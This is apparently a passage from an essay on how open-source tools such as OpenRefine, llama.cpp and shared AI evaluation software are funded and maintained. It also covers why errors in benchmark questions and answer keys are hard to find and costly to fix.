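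OpenRefine describes relying on grants as "risky and unpredictable". Many of its applications had failed, some funders had restricted their grants to Europe or to AI, and a single grant now rarely covered a full year. Funders also preferred "breakthroughs" to maintenance. This is one project's experience, and recent rejections may have made the team more pessimistic, but OpenRefine says other project leaders and funders had noticed the same change.

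A new test for a medical chatbot should attract AI funding more easily than a data-cleaning tool such as OpenRefine does. By the test's fourth year, when the work consists of replacing questions and checking guidelines, funders may see it as no more of a breakthrough than OpenRefine.

OpenRefine's most promising idea is to let institutions "procure" its support instead of donating. They would pay for benefits such as webinars and newsletters, and the software would stay free. This could make payment easier for a university or hospital that has a budget for software but not for gifts. At $2,000 a year each, 70 institutions would cover OpenRefine's costs. The clinical test would need only 13 at that price, but the test is worth only $1,200 a year to each deployer.

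### How llama.cpp ended up inside Hugging Face

llama.cpp is free software that lets people run AI models on their own computers instead of paying to use a distant server. Its creator, Georgi Gerganov, founded a company called ggml.ai in June 2023 to support it, with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts many of the models that llama.cpp runs.

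*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the software to find out who made them. The share from individual contributors fell from about 65% in the first few months to about 30% in 2026, as companies and the core team did more. Companies that released AI models did little to make them run. Among 69 model families with at least five changes each, the typical owner made none. The core team made 34% of the changes, and people with no known employer made 30%.

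Hardware makers contributed more, because software that runs well on their chips helps sell them. By 2026 Nvidia was making about half of the changes to one component meant to work on every manufacturer's graphics chips, and at least one of its additions worked only on Nvidia's own. Lee and colleagues counted changes rather than hours, so their figures don't measure each group's effort.

The takeover gave the developers secure jobs, and llama.cpp kept its open licence. Hugging Face benefits if its website remains the usual place to find models, so it has good reason to keep the software working. It can also influence what its employees work on. Lee and colleagues argue that the early investment gave the project time but no lasting institution, which made a takeover the easiest way to pay for maintenance. They want the US government to fund this kind of work through a programme modelled on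 the National Science Foundation's programme for open-source projects. Public programmes don't suit every project, however, and OpenRefine had considered a similar one from the same foundation but decided not to apply.

If a company that sells AI took over an evaluation tool in the same way, its employees would maintain the software that scores its products. An open licence would let unhappy users copy the code and continue without the company, but they would need to find and pay their own maintainers.

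### Who looks after shared evaluation software

Two widely used collections of tests already depend on this kind of support. The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that runs models on standard benchmarks and scores their answers. When EleutherAI set up its non-profit institute in 2023, its backers included Hugging Face, the AI company Stability AI and Nat Friedman, who also backed ggml.ai. They supported the group's research as a whole, so staff presumably have to divide their time between the harness and other projects.

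Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit. The institute created the library with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute, and outside contributors have written many of the tests. Government backing gives the library a stronger base than donations would, but exposes it to changes in British policy.

Both projects have ways to deal with faulty tests. The harness gives each test a version number, which maintainers raise when a change could affect scores. Inspect Evals asks contributors to compare their results with those in the original research. This can catch mistakes in the new code, but a faithful copy will still reproduce any errors in the original answer key.

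Scoring code can have a large effect on results. In 2023 Hugging Face found that one of Meta's models scored about 49% on the exam benchmark MMLU with EleutherAI's harness and 64% with the benchmark's original code. Both programs used the same questions, but they presented them differently and used different methods to decide which answer the model had chosen. People noticed because Meta had already published a higher score, and EleutherAI updated the harness.

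An evaluation's scoring program is like other open-source software in that programmers use it, many projects need the same repairs, and a fix for one user helps the rest. If 50 local tests shared a scoring program with a budget the size of OpenRefine's, each test's share would be only $2,800 a year. Adding another test would cost very little.

### Why test questions are harder to maintain

More users usually make software better, because they find bugs. Lerner and Tirole cite an estimate that five people report errors for every one who contributes code. Wider use of test questions also makes them more likely to leak into training data. A maintainer may therefore want many people to use the scoring code but only a few to see the questions.

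Mistakes in test questions are also harder to notice than software bugs, which are more likely to cause visible trouble. Users notice when a program crashes, and even the carefully hidden xz backdoor slowed computers down enough to make Freund suspicious, though Heartbleed went unnoticed for years. If 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, the test still runs normally and gives a believable score. A chatbot that answered every question correctly would get 98%, and nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

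Popularity doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a benchmark's mistakes. MMLU had been one of the most popular AI benchmarks for years when Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions in 2024. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Few AI researchers know enough virology to spot a wrong answer, and far fewer people would look at a local medical test in Kinyarwanda.

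One cheap check is to look for questions on which several good models agree with each other but not with the reference answer. If this picked out 30 of the 1,000 questions, a clinician could review them in five hours, at ten minutes each, for $150. She would sometimes find that the models were wrong, for example because they didn't know Rwanda's latest guidelines. The check would also miss any mistake that the models shared with the reference answer.

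When a maintainer corrects a question, rescoring old results costs much less if the team has saved every model's answers. If the team has tested ten models and 20 reference answers change, people need to regrade only 200 answers, which costs $300 instead of $15,000 for all 10,000.

It is also harder to replace the maintainer of a niche test. Suppose one user in 1,000 is able and willing to take over a project. A program with 100,000 users would have about 100 candidates, while a test with 40 would probably have none. Under the free-riding model, members of a small group should be less tempted to wait for others to act, but this doesn't help if none of the 40 deployers employs anyone with the necessary medical, technical and language skills and a free afternoon every week.
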